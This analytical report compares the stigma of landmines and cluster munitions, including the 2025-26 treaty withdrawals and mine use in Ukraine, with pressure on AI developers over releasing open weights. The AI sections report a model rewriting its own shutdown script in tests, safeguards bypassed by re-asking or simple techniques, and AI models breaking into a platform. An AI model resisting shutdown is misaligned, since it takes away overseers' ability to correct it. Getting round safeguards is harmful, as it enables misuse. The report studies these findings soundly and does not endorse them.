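Governments used mines less as more countries ratified the treaty, whether or not they had joined it themselves. The estimated coefficient is about −0.04 for each additional country in both the simple and the corrected model, so ten more ratifications would reduce a 50 percent chance of mine use to about 35 percent.

Gleditsch and colleagues interpret the number of ratifications as a measure of international reputation. As more countries renounce a weapon, a government that uses it stands out more and has more partners who may object. If the coefficient captures this effect, it is the best statistical evidence that stigma restrained governments that never consented to the ban.

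But the number of ratifications is the same for every government in a given year, and between 2000 and 2009 it only rose. Anything else that changed steadily over the decade would produce the same pattern. Wars may have wound down, armies may have switched to other weapons, and old stocks may have deteriorated. If a model includes the number of ratifications but does not separately control for time, its estimate of the treaty's effect will include the effects of any such changes.

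The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026 have reduced the number of treaty members, but they don't provide a clean test of reputation's effect, because the war that prompted them has also increased mine use. A more informative test would compare governments within the same year by how many of their allies, neighbours or trading partners had joined. If reputation matters, governments with more treaty members among their close partners should use fewer mines than others facing similar threats.

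## The war in Ukraine and the states that left the treaties

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 gave several treaty members a reason to want weapons they had given up. Ukraine has laid anti-personnel mines while still a member of the Ottawa Treaty. Five other countries that border Russia have left that treaty, and Lithuania has also left the cluster convention. None of the five was at war, so each had time to weigh other governments' disapproval against the chance of needing the weapons.

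### What Russia used and what it said

Russian forces have laid at least 13 types of anti-personnel mine in Ukraine. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines calls this the most widespread use of such mines in decades. Many of the mines date from Soviet times, but Russia made some as recently as 2021. That year it first publicly displayed the POM-3, a mine scattered by rocket or truck and set off by ground vibrations. Russian soldiers have also rigged hand grenades with tripwires around their positions. About 132,000 square kilometres of Ukraine, more than a fifth of the country, may be contaminated, according to an official Ukrainian figure from February 2026 cited in Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

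Since late 2023 Russian soldiers have posted videos of themselves laying mines by drone. Human Rights Watch verified footage from channels linked to the Russian military in which drones drop small plastic blast mines on residential areas of Kherson. A resident of a nearby settlement said some of the mines arrived in plastic bags, possibly to disguise them. One channel commented on its footage that its pilots did not hit civilians. The people running it were willing to show mines being dropped but did not want to be seen as attacking civilians.

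Russia's leaders have been more guarded. In July 2023, days after the United States announced its first shipment of cluster munitions to Ukraine, Vladimir Putin said on television that he regarded their use as a crime. He claimed that Russia had not used any yet, and he reserved the right to respond in kind. But according to Human Rights Watch (2025), Russia had been firing them since 2022, both old stocks and newly developed models.

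In July 2025 Russia's foreign ministry said it had evidence that Ukrainian forces had repeatedly used anti-personnel mines, according to Counter-IED Report's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations*. When the campaign published its 2026 findings, the Russian state news agency Sputnik ran a story about Ukraine breaking the treaty, *人權組織：基輔方面違反國際公約生產並使用殺傷人員地雷* (2026). Russia rejects the treaty and votes against it at the United Nations, but its officials and state media evidently expect foreign audiences to think worse of a country that lays mines. That expectation has not visibly limited what the Russian army does.

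Russia, which has accepted the CCW's revised protocol on mines, also breaks a pattern that seemed to support Adam Bower's argument: states outside the Mine Ban Treaty that had accepted the protocol were not laying mines.

### Ukraine's use of both weapons

Ukraine never joined the cluster convention. It openly asked the United States for cluster shells and was still using cluster munitions in 2025.

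Ukraine was much more defensive about mines than about cluster munitions, which it discussed freely. In June 2024 it told the other members of the mine ban treaty that it was meeting its obligations and investigating possible use by its own soldiers, and it said much the same a year later. It has yet to finish investigating reports that its forces fired mines by rocket into the Izium area in 2022, when Russia occupied the city. Since the government and the war were the same, the likeliest reason for the difference is that Ukraine had signed the mine ban treaty but not the one on cluster munitions. Membership affected what Ukraine said, but it did not keep Ukrainian forces from using mines.

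Much of the evidence comes from the soldiers themselves:

- In January 2025 a Ukrainian unit posted pictures of American artillery shells that each carry 36 anti-personnel mines. Russian channels later showed mines of that type on the ground in the Kharkiv region and in Russia's Kursk region.
- A Ukrainian soldier described on video a home-made mine, partly 3D-printed, that a drone drops and that then throws out four tripwires.
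- Another design, shown by a Russian soldier, adds a microwave motion sensor with a range of about 15 metres to a Soviet mine.
- In April 2025 a Ukrainian commander told *Le Monde* about home-made mines his men called "ginger cookies".

The campaign's researchers could not confirm exactly where any of these mines fell, and some of the footage came from the Russian side. In 2025 they considered the scale of Ukraine's mine use unclear. According to the Associated Press, the 2026 edition of their report lists Ukraine among the governments found to be using mines.

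The *Le Monde* article also quoted the deputy director of a humanitarian demining centre, who saw no reason for Ukraine to stop laying mines. "Moral considerations have no place when defending oneself," he said. Campaigners had always counted on deminers to argue against mines.

Ukraine also had plenty of factory-made mines. It inherited a large Soviet stockpile and destroyed more than 3.4 million mines between 1999 and 2020, but it still held almost as many when it last reported. Ukraine had to destroy them all by June 2010. Other treaty members had let the breach continue for more than a decade before Russia's invasion gave Ukraine a use for the remaining mines.

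### The attempt to suspend the Ottawa Treaty

On 29 June 2025 Ukraine announced that it would withdraw from the Mine Ban Treaty, according to The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025). Withdrawing would not have freed it to use mines, because a withdrawal does not take effect while the member is at war. On 18 July it instead told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty. Under a draft law, the suspension would last until the end of the war, and the law set criteria for deciding when the war had ended.

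The draft law relied on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which in some cases lets a state suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. Ukraine argued that it had joined the mine ban relying on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it, and that Russia's invasion had removed this basis for joining.

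The campaign's best reply is that the parties must not have foreseen the change. The governments that wrote the Ottawa Treaty plainly foresaw war, since they banned mines "under any circumstances" and blocked withdrawal during a conflict. Ukraine accepted those terms when it joined.

Article 73 of the Vienna Convention provides only that the convention does not prejudge questions arising from the outbreak of hostilities, which leaves them to other rules of international law. The campaign overstates the article when it also argues that it stops a state from invoking changed circumstances during armed conflict. But the other rules are unlikely to let a state use war as grounds for suspending a treaty written for wartime.

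Several governments sent formal objections to the United Nations. Ukraine did not attend the members' annual meeting in December 2025. The meeting's final report stated that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation", as Abramson records, and called on Ukraine to keep engaging with the other members.

This was a clear legal rejection, but the members had few ways to enforce it. Ukraine received the most foreign money for dealing with mines, $252 million in 2024, a third of the world total according to Landmine Monitor. Donors could have threatened to cut that aid, but the cuts would have hurt Ukrainian civilians living among mines that Russia had laid.

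### The withdrawals

On 6 March 2025, Lithuania became the first state to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Its government had argued that a country preparing to defend itself against Russia should not rule out a weapon that Russia uses. The Monitor does not list Lithuania among the countries that produce cluster munitions or reserve the right to produce them.

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Treaty. They said security in the region had "fundamentally deteriorated" and their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" to defend NATO's eastern flank. Finland's prime minister followed on 1 April, saying that Finland faced no immediate military threat but that leaving would let it prepare for changes in a more versatile way.

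| Country | Gave notice | Left the Ottawa Treaty | Plans for anti-personnel mines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | No production announced by late 2025 |
| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | No production announced by late 2025 |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Intends to produce them |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | Plans to produce them in large numbers |
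| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Plans to produce them in large numbers |

Poland's preparations are the best documented. Two days after the ministers' statement, the trade press reported that Poland was considering a million mines for its borders with Russia and Belarus. By mid-2026 it was consulting manufacturers about supply contracts, and Belma, a company in Bydgoszcz, hoped to make millions of mines, according to Geekweek's *Miny przeciwpiechotne wracają. Firma z Bydgoszczy chce ich produkować miliony*. In November 2026, Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* reported that Poland and Finland were planning to make millions of mines. Finland had kept only a little over 12,000 for training, so it would have to rebuild almost its entire stock.

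The five countries have left the mine ban treaty and started preparing to acquire mines, but the 2026 edition of Landmine Monitor lists none of them among the governments laying mines.

### Would mines help against Russia?

Some of these countries' armies had recently said they did not need anti-personnel mines. In June 2022, more than three months after the invasion, the Finnish Defence Forces said that the mines were not a critical capability and that they had adapted to doing without them. Latvia's armed forces reviewed the treaty in January 2024 and advised against leaving. In December 2024, three months before the ministers' statement, the commander of Estonia's forces told a parliamentary committee that the country could meet its military objectives without withdrawing.

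The Latvian commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, gave the fullest reasons. He said more modern weapons could achieve the same effect as mines or a greater one, and mines were only a small part of the barriers that stop an advance. They did little, he said, against mechanised infantry and heavily armed units. He added that minefields had to be watched around the clock, which would take a lot of soldiers in peacetime.

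Fighting in Ukraine has weakened two of these objections. Russian infantry have often attacked on foot, and mines that would not stop an armoured vehicle can stop them. In April 2025 a Ukrainian unit posted video of drones apparently dropping mines to keep Russian soldiers from slipping into its positions. A unit that can lay mines by drone when an attack is coming does not need to guard a minefield for years. But it may also leave mines in unrecorded places, and *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), from the demining charity MAG, describes drone-laid mines as a growing humanitarian concern.

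Ukraine's foreign ministry argues more broadly that Russia's mass use of mines creates "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". Being allowed to lay anti-personnel mines would not help Ukrainian troops cross Russian minefields, but it could help them slow Russian attacks, according to military analysts cited by The Star. How much it would help is hard to measure, because anti-vehicle mines, artillery and attack drones, all of which the treaty allows, usually cover the same ground. The useful comparison is therefore between a defence with those three weapons and one that also has anti-personnel mines.

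Campaigners respond that mines harm civilians. Handicap International's *Landminen im Faktencheck* points out that most victims are civilians and that heavy rain can move mines away from where soldiers laid them. Finland and Poland would lay mines on their own territory, so most of the civilians harmed would be their own citizens. Both governments therefore have a reason to mark and record minefields carefully, whatever other countries think.

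It is difficult to tell whether the governments had better military evidence than their commanders gave in public. Finland finished its own review in March 2025 but did not publish it. In their joint statement, the ministers asked for freedom of choice without explaining what anti-personnel mines would do that other weapons could not. In the 1990s, campaigners forced governments to explain in public why they needed mines. This time governments gave reasons for leaving, but very little that outsiders could check.

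### How other members reacted

UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he was "gravely concerned" and launched a campaign to defend the disarmament treaties. The president of the International Committee of the Red Cross warned that a global consensus was starting to fracture. More than 80,000 people across Europe signed a petition against leaving, and 101 Nobel laureates published a statement of concern about the threats that mines and cluster munitions pose to civilians.

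Governments were more cautious. At least 22 treaty members voiced deep concern, including seven NATO allies: Belgium, Canada, Germany, Norway, Spain, Türkiye and Britain. The campaign called the public reaction of members and others "relatively muted". Lithuania's exit from the cluster convention had drawn condemnation from at least 47 countries, although that convention has about fifty fewer members than the mine treaty. The two counts may not measure quite the same thing, but a government may also find it easier to condemn one small state than five allies acting together.

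At the December 2025 meeting, some delegations acknowledged the security concerns of the departing states. The final report expressed "regret" and called the withdrawals a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this wording was too weak. The campaign's account of the reactions includes statements and appeals, but no loss of aid, trade or military cooperation. NATO governments wanted a strong defence on the Russian border, so they could not punish the countries providing it.

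### Finland, Poland and Bower's argument

Finland did not join the Ottawa Treaty until 2012, and Poland, which had signed in 1997, did not ratify it until the same year. In 2015 Bower cited both as examples of the norm changing how states viewed their own security. He argued that they had come to believe they could defend themselves without mines, and had not simply given in to pressure while privately wishing to keep them.

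Finland's record before 2025 gives him some support. In June 2022 its army said it had adapted to the mine ban, though Russia's invasion of Ukraine had given it a good excuse to say otherwise. In October 2024 Finland and the other Nordic countries jointly reaffirmed the treaty and urged every state to join without delay. Within six months the Finnish government announced that Finland was leaving.

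If Bower meant that the norm had permanently changed how Finland and Poland saw their security, the withdrawals show that he was wrong. They are consistent with a weaker claim, that the norm made both states unwilling to return to mines unless the threat grew much greater. But this claim is hard to test, because one can explain any withdrawal afterwards by saying that the threat had grown enough.

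A sudden rise in threat cannot fully explain Finland's decision to leave the mine treaty. Finland applied to join NATO within three months of the invasion, abandoning decades of military non-alignment, but took more than three years to decide to leave the treaty. By then it was in NATO and better protected than in 2022. The treaty may have delayed the decision, or mines may have been a low priority. Fears in early 2025 that the United States would do less to defend Europe may also have played a part.

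The other four countries' announcement probably also influenced Finland, which announced its own decision two weeks later, when it would no longer be leaving alone. Richard Price had argued that governments joined the ban partly because others were joining and membership had become a mark of respectability. The same process can work in reverse if several well-regarded democracies leave together.

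Norway belongs to NATO and borders Russia, like the five countries that left, but it stayed in the mine ban treaty and criticised their decision. Its border with Russia is short and far from its main cities, so it has less use for mines. It also hosted the final negotiations on the treaty and launched the process that led to the cluster convention, so leaving would have been more embarrassing. We cannot tell from one case which difference mattered more, but a border with Russia was not enough by itself to make a government leave.

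### Did the norm fail?

Critics can argue that the ban lasted only while its members felt safe. The five governments accepted international disapproval to regain the option of using mines, which some of their own commanders had recently called unnecessary. If they had expected the stigma to do them serious harm, they would probably have waited until they were sure they needed mines. They were right not to expect this, since they faced mostly criticism.

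However, part of the haste came from the treaty's rules. A government that waits until it is attacked can no longer withdraw, as Ukraine discovered. This rule was meant to hold members to the ban during a war, but it also gives a country that fears war a reason to leave while it is still at peace. Early withdrawal is therefore weaker evidence of indifference to the norm than it first appears.

Defenders of the ban stress that the five states left openly, when they could have stayed in and secretly built up stocks. They gave notice, explained their reasons and remained bound for another six months. This suggests that they took their legal commitment seriously. It gives less reason to expect that stigma will restrain them, and stigma is the only restraint the treaty still offers now that they are no longer legally bound. All five still belong to the CCW's revised protocol on mines, which would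 let them lay long-lasting mines in marked and guarded fields. If they limit themselves to that, or to self-destructing mines, they will be acting as Bower expected states outside the treaty to act.

Defenders also point to the cluster convention. Human Rights Watch reports that no member has used cluster munitions since governments adopted the convention in 2008. It had 112 members when Vanuatu joined in September 2025 and still had 112 a year later, so Lithuania's exit has not led many others to leave. This record is some evidence that the convention restrains its members, since several of them, including Britain, had used the weapon before. But no member has had to fight off a full-scale invasion while bound by the convention. Ukraine has used mines while fighting off such an invasion as a member of the Ottawa Treaty.

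## Attempts to discourage the release of AI models

No treaty restricts the publication of AI models, so developers that withhold weights do so for other reasons. In 2026 two Chinese companies attached safety conditions to releasing their strongest models. Z.ai delayed one set of weights by about two weeks, and DeepSeek wrote rules for withholding future ones. Neither company attributed its decision to outside criticism. Open weights also had powerful defenders that year, and companies could expect criticism for favoring restrictions as well as for publishing weights.

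### How close open models are to closed ones

Chinese developers publish the most capable open-weight models. The best known of these developers are DeepSeek, Z.ai (called Zhipu AI in China), Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi K3) and Alibaba (which makes Qwen). Amazon and the French company Mistral also publish weights. Meta had seemed to abandon open models, but in August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a family of models small enough to run on a laptop. It also said it planned to release the weights of another model, Muse Spark 1.2, as Fortune (2026) reported.

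Closed models, which people can use only through a website, an app or a programming interface, are still stronger than open ones. In October 2026 they held the top eight places in a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Open models trailed by only a few months, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months before it. Through most of 2025, the gap between open-weight and closed models had been six to ten months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found that GLM-5.2's hacking skills matched those of a closed model four months older.

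The open models' safeguards did little to stop the British testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers got around this by asking again. V4-Pro was also cheap, at $1.19 for one long simulated attack, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and about $85 for the comparable closed models. Low prices attract legitimate customers, but they also make attacks cheaper.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. On CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming software flaws, it scored 84.5 percent, slightly above the best closed models. It was further behind on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks:

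| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Closed | 76.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Closed, vetted users only | 78.0% |

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports these scores and a milder result for Kimi K3. The American and British institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July on 41 tasks. The most serious outcome was running code of the model's own choosing on the target, which Kimi K3 never achieved. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it in an average of 20 tasks. A model can therefore come close to the leaders on general benchmarks and still be much less dangerous in a particular field.

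### Z.ai's two-week delay

On 14 August Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks while it finished security assessments and strengthened its safeguards. It planned to let selected security partners try the model first and to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) quotes the company as acknowledging that the model's skills created "clear dual-use risks".

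Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified delaying open weights on safety grounds before.

If GLM-5.3 trailed the closed models by four to seven months, as its predecessor did, the two-week delay gave defenders roughly a tenth more time to prepare. Z.ai gave up little revenue by waiting, because it was already selling access to GLM-5.3 on its own servers. During those two weeks, other companies could not download the model and sell access at a lower price. Z.ai also published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version, during the same period.

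Z.ai also could not keep most of its safeguards in place once it released the weights. It had built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Someone who downloads the weights can run them without the screening and monitoring, and AISI says that people with access to the weights can often easily reverse refusal training. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people would use or modify the published model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

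Anthropic objected after the release of GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), published on 29 September, reported that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. It concluded that the release had significantly increased malicious hackers' capabilities, while accepting that defenders could benefit too.

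Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells only closed access to its Claude models, so it benefits if customers come to see open models as reckless. That is a reason to check the bypass rates, but Z.ai and the British institute had also described the underlying problem.

The objection came too late to affect the decision. Two weeks later, MIT Technology Review still described GLM-5.3 as free for anyone to download and modify.

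### DeepSeek's rules for future models

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page policy on when it will release weights. It had already commissioned Concordia AI to test one of its models, and Concordia published the results on 25 November. In one experiment, the model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40 percent of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12 percent of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without those guardrails.

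DeepSeek will now decide separately whether to offer a model through its own website and programming interface and whether to publish the weights. It must test any model it plans to publish without the guardrails that run on its servers, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains. The assessment covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area DeepSeek compares the new model with the strongest open models and with the leading closed ones, then places it in one of three tiers:

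- **L1:** The model is weaker than the strongest open model. DeepSeek may publish the weights once the model has passed the applicable safety assessment.
- **L2:** The model matches or beats the strongest open model but not the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must analyse how close the model is to its red lines, favour safeguards that still work after release, consider releasing in stages, and get approval from its ethics committee.
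- **L3:** The model matches or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless it has documented a sufficient safety margin below its red lines.

*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) sets out these conditions and notes that the committee has at least seven members, all from DeepSeek's management and teams. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) adds that the company may invite outside experts when it needs them.

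Because the tiers are relative, the limits depend on what DeepSeek's competitors publish. Suppose DeepSeek used ExploitBench scores to judge hacking skills and had a model that scored 50. While Kimi K3 was the strongest open model in the table, at 32.2, DeepSeek's model would have been in L2. Once Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4, DeepSeek's model would have dropped to L1 and needed no special approval, even though it would be just as dangerous.

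The argument for this is reasonable, since attackers who can already download a stronger model may not gain much from another weaker one. But if every developer reasons this way, the accepted level of risk rises each time one of them goes further. DeepSeek's policy partly allows for this by requiring assessors to record a release's cumulative contribution to a risk as well as its marginal one. It is not clear how much weight the cumulative figure will carry against a low tier.

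DeepSeek can drop the policy whenever it wants, and it sets the red lines, measures the margin and appoints the committee itself. 刘 doubts whether such commitments will hold when safety requirements conflict with commercial interests. DeepSeek also reaffirmed its commitment to open weights, so the policy does not mean that it now sees them as disreputable.

### Stigma and the other reasons for caution

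Z.ai and DeepSeek both presented their decisions as safety judgements, and some evidence suggests they meant it. Z.ai had doubled its model's score at building attacks in a single update. DeepSeek had paid for an outside evaluation that found worrying behaviour in its model. DeepSeek's policy came out about a week after the evaluation was published, so the company had probably been drafting it for longer than that.

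Other developers also set an example of restraint. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Z.ai criticised such restrictions and said advanced defensive tools should be available to small security teams and open-source developers. But its own announcement echoed Anthropic's language, and its release began with a select group of partners. DeepSeek's policy likewise followed announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic that they had paused or postponed training to improve their safeguards.

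The threat of regulation could have had the same effect. In July 2026, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported warnings from policy analysts that Beijing might soon change its approach to open models. In a speech on AI that month, Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also told his audience to "ensure security and controllability". *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concluded that the government wanted both and had not yet decided how to balance them. A company facing this uncertainty might write its own rules, hoping to avoid stricter ones or to show officials what workable rules look like.

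Chinese developers also had to consider officials in Washington, who were discussing action against Chinese models. Z.ai's models were becoming popular with Western programmers, and a reputation for recklessness could have driven those customers away or strengthened the case for a ban. This is the most plausible way outside disapproval could have influenced Z.ai, though it works through fear of losing business and market access as much as through shame.

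Companies with the world's best models may also have a commercial reason to keep them closed, because they can charge more for access if nobody else can run the models. If DeepSeek one day keeps an L3 model closed, the decision will protect both the public from misuse and the company's sales from competition, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which mattered more. A developer that also declined to sell access to its closed model would give much clearer evidence of a safety motive.

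Z.ai could have released the weights on the first day without comment, and DeepSeek could have kept its rules private, so both companies seem to expect someone to want an explanation. Neither has said who, but it might be customers, regulators, other developers or their own staff. So far, only Z.ai has withheld anything, and it did so only briefly.

### The American fight over a ban

Open weights became a political issue in the United States in July 2026, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of stealing American research through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Officials were also reportedly reviving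 a plan to ban Chinese models.

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (22 July 2026) described the two leading American laboratories as sharing concerns about open models. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep smaller competitors out. Both laboratories make most of their money from closed models, so the suspicion was reasonable even if their concerns were sincere.

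Two days later Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which asked the government to avoid premature restrictions. It had 25 signatories at first, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* observed that none of them sold access to a closed frontier model. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed. They gave several reasons:

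- Startups, universities and public bodies can build on an advanced model without training one or paying the highest prices.
- Competition among developers, cloud providers and chipmakers lowers costs and spreads the benefits.
- Customers keep control of their data and do not depend on a single supplier.
- Defenders need models as capable as those that attackers use, and outside researchers can find and fix weaknesses in an open model.

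The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because nobody can recall the weights after release and modified copies are hard to trace. They argued that relying on a few closed models is also risky, since attackers can breach them and outsiders may not notice when they fail.

At least one good example supports the signatories' position. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because safeguards on American frontier models had blocked its requests. The signatories also had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and cloud companies can charge for hosting open models they did not pay to train.

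OpenAI and Google both signed within days of the Axios article. Fortune (2026) questioned whether the leading companies sincerely supported keeping Chinese models available. Signing committed OpenAI to little, since it did not have to publish any weights. But it shows that a prominent company preferred to be seen among the defenders of openness.

Anthropic did not sign. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the company's response. He noted that people had accused Anthropic of seeking a ban to protect its business, wrote that it had never advocated one, and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". In this exchange, wanting to restrict open weights was embarrassing enough that a company had to deny it.

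The letter did not settle American policy, and in mid-August the administration was still considering how to regulate open models. Even a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models would have left the weights online for everyone else.

### What advocates of limits want

Amodei accepted much of the letter but rejected its claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. He worried most about biology. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly weaponise a dangerous virus using widely available materials, while a vaccine programme takes years even in the best case.

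He proposed mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model before release, whether open or closed and wherever it came from. Less capable models from startups and universities would be exempt. If tests showed that an open model posed extra risk that its developer could not reduce, regulators would have a specific reason to object to it. He also argued that a ban on use by American businesses would do little to prevent attacks, because the people planning them are unlikely to run legitimate American businesses.

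Amodei acknowledged that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to agree. He thought it might, at least on biological weapons, because it has the same interest in preventing them. His other proposals, to keep advanced chips out of China and stop large-scale distillation, would slow Chinese developers. They would also help Anthropic commercially, which makes it easier for those developers to dismiss his safety arguments as self-interested.

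The largest organised appeal of the summer concerned the pace of automated AI development, not open weights. In *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to control that pace. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. They were concerned that companies under competitive pressure would use AI to speed up AI research, which mostly happens inside laboratories before publication.

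Some who want much stricter limits think open weights are a distraction. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) argues that the greatest danger comes from AI that improves itself, so frontier development should halt altogether. It contends that present open models are not capable enough to improve themselves and that smaller laboratories lack the computing power to try. The author discloses working for a company that serves open models. The argument is about loss of control, so it does little to answer Amodei's concern about attackers who misuse a model that cannot improve itself.

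Advocates of limits disagree about what developers should stop doing. Anthropic objects to publishing a capable model without adequate testing and safeguards, the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* want to be able to slow research, and danielms wants to stop frontier research. None of them asks developers to stop releasing open weights altogether. Without an agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release, a developer can answer its critics as Z.ai did, by pointing to tests, partners and a short delay, and then publish.

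They would also get little help from the companies that distribute or fund models. Hugging Face and GitHub, where developers share models and code, signed the July letter. So did the cloud providers Amazon, Microsoft and Google, investors such as Andreessen Horowitz, and Ollama, whose software runs models on people's own computers. Any of them could still refuse to host or fund a particular model, but as a group they have publicly committed to keeping open weights available.

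## What the cases have in common and how they apply to dangerous AI weights

Four conditions accompanied restraint in the weapons cases. People could see the victims, everyone knew which weapon critics meant, the weapon's owner had an adequate alternative, and the owner needed the goodwill of those who objected. Open weights only partly meet each condition.

There seems to be no published proposal to treat open weights as campaigners treated mines, so the comparison is an inference from the weapons cases. Two works come close. *From Landmines to Algorithms* (Kamnerdrat, 2026) applies the lessons of the Ottawa Process to autonomous weapons. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* recommends that middle powers make a binding agreement without waiting for the superpowers. This closely resembles the Ottawa strategy, but the agreement would cover building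 superintelligence, not publishing weights.

### The cases side by side

| Actor | Route of pressure | What changed | When the need rose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, mines | Congress, allies, campaigners | Ended exports, gave up persistent types | Sent mines to Ukraine, lifted most limits on use |
| United States, cluster munitions | Allies, Congress | Moved stocks out of Norway and Britain | Sent shells to Ukraine, ordered a new type |
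| India | Diplomacy, standing abroad | Limited mine exports | Laid about two million mines in 2001–02 |
| Myanmar's army | Few partners it needed | Claimed to use mines sparingly | Mined much of the country |
| Finland, Poland, Baltic states | Treaty membership | Gave up anti-personnel mines | Left the treaty, no new use found |
| Saudi Arabia | Britain, an arms supplier | Renounced one old British bomb | Kept its other types |
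| Textron | Export approvals, lost orders | Stopped production | No return reported |
| Singapore Technologies Engineering | Investors | Stopped making both weapons | No return reported |
| Hanwha | Investors, foreign business | Sold its cluster munition business | The buyer kept producing |
| Armed groups that signed Geneva Call's deed | Standing, monitoring | Probably used fewer mines | Unclear |

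Governments showed less restraint when they feared for their own territory or an ally's. The companies have stayed out of the business, but none of them depended on the weapon to survive. Hanwha is the most useful case because its circumstances changed while the company and the weapon stayed the same. It resisted the stigma while it had one customer, then yielded to it once it had foreign sales to protect.

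The date of an assessment also matters. In February 2024, CNA's *The Work of the Mine Ban Treaty Is Unfinished* could state that the United States had followed most of the treaty's stipulations. Nine months later, the United States sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine.

Ten well-documented cases are too few to show which condition mattered most. The conditions also tend to occur together, since a rich exporter usually has both foreign partners to please and the money to develop a replacement.

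### Victims nobody has seen yet

Surgeons could count mine injuries and photograph the victims. In Yemen, investigators found Textron's name on a bomb casing. Critics of open weights have little evidence of this kind. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, which argues for stricter testing, found few concrete examples of serious harm from DeepSeek's models apart from some reported cyberattacks, and concluded that the V3.2 model was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. Later models are more capable, but the worst harms critics fear have not yet happened. Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack, and makes nine predictions that events could prove wrong.

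Kamnerdrat regards this as a main reason the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, launched in 2013, has not won a treaty on autonomous weapons. The harm was still anticipated, so opponents could call the campaign futuristic or alarmist. The campaign's academics and large advocacy groups also disagreed about which arguments to use, and unlike the mine campaign, it never split the great powers from their allies.

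Advocates can build revulsion by comparing dangerous AI weights to weapons people already fear, as the mine campaigners did by comparing mines to poison gas. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in November 2026 that within a year open models could pose a threat comparable to arming billions of people, according to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026). The comparison is vivid, but it is a forecast, which a developer can dispute more easily than hospital records of mine injuries.

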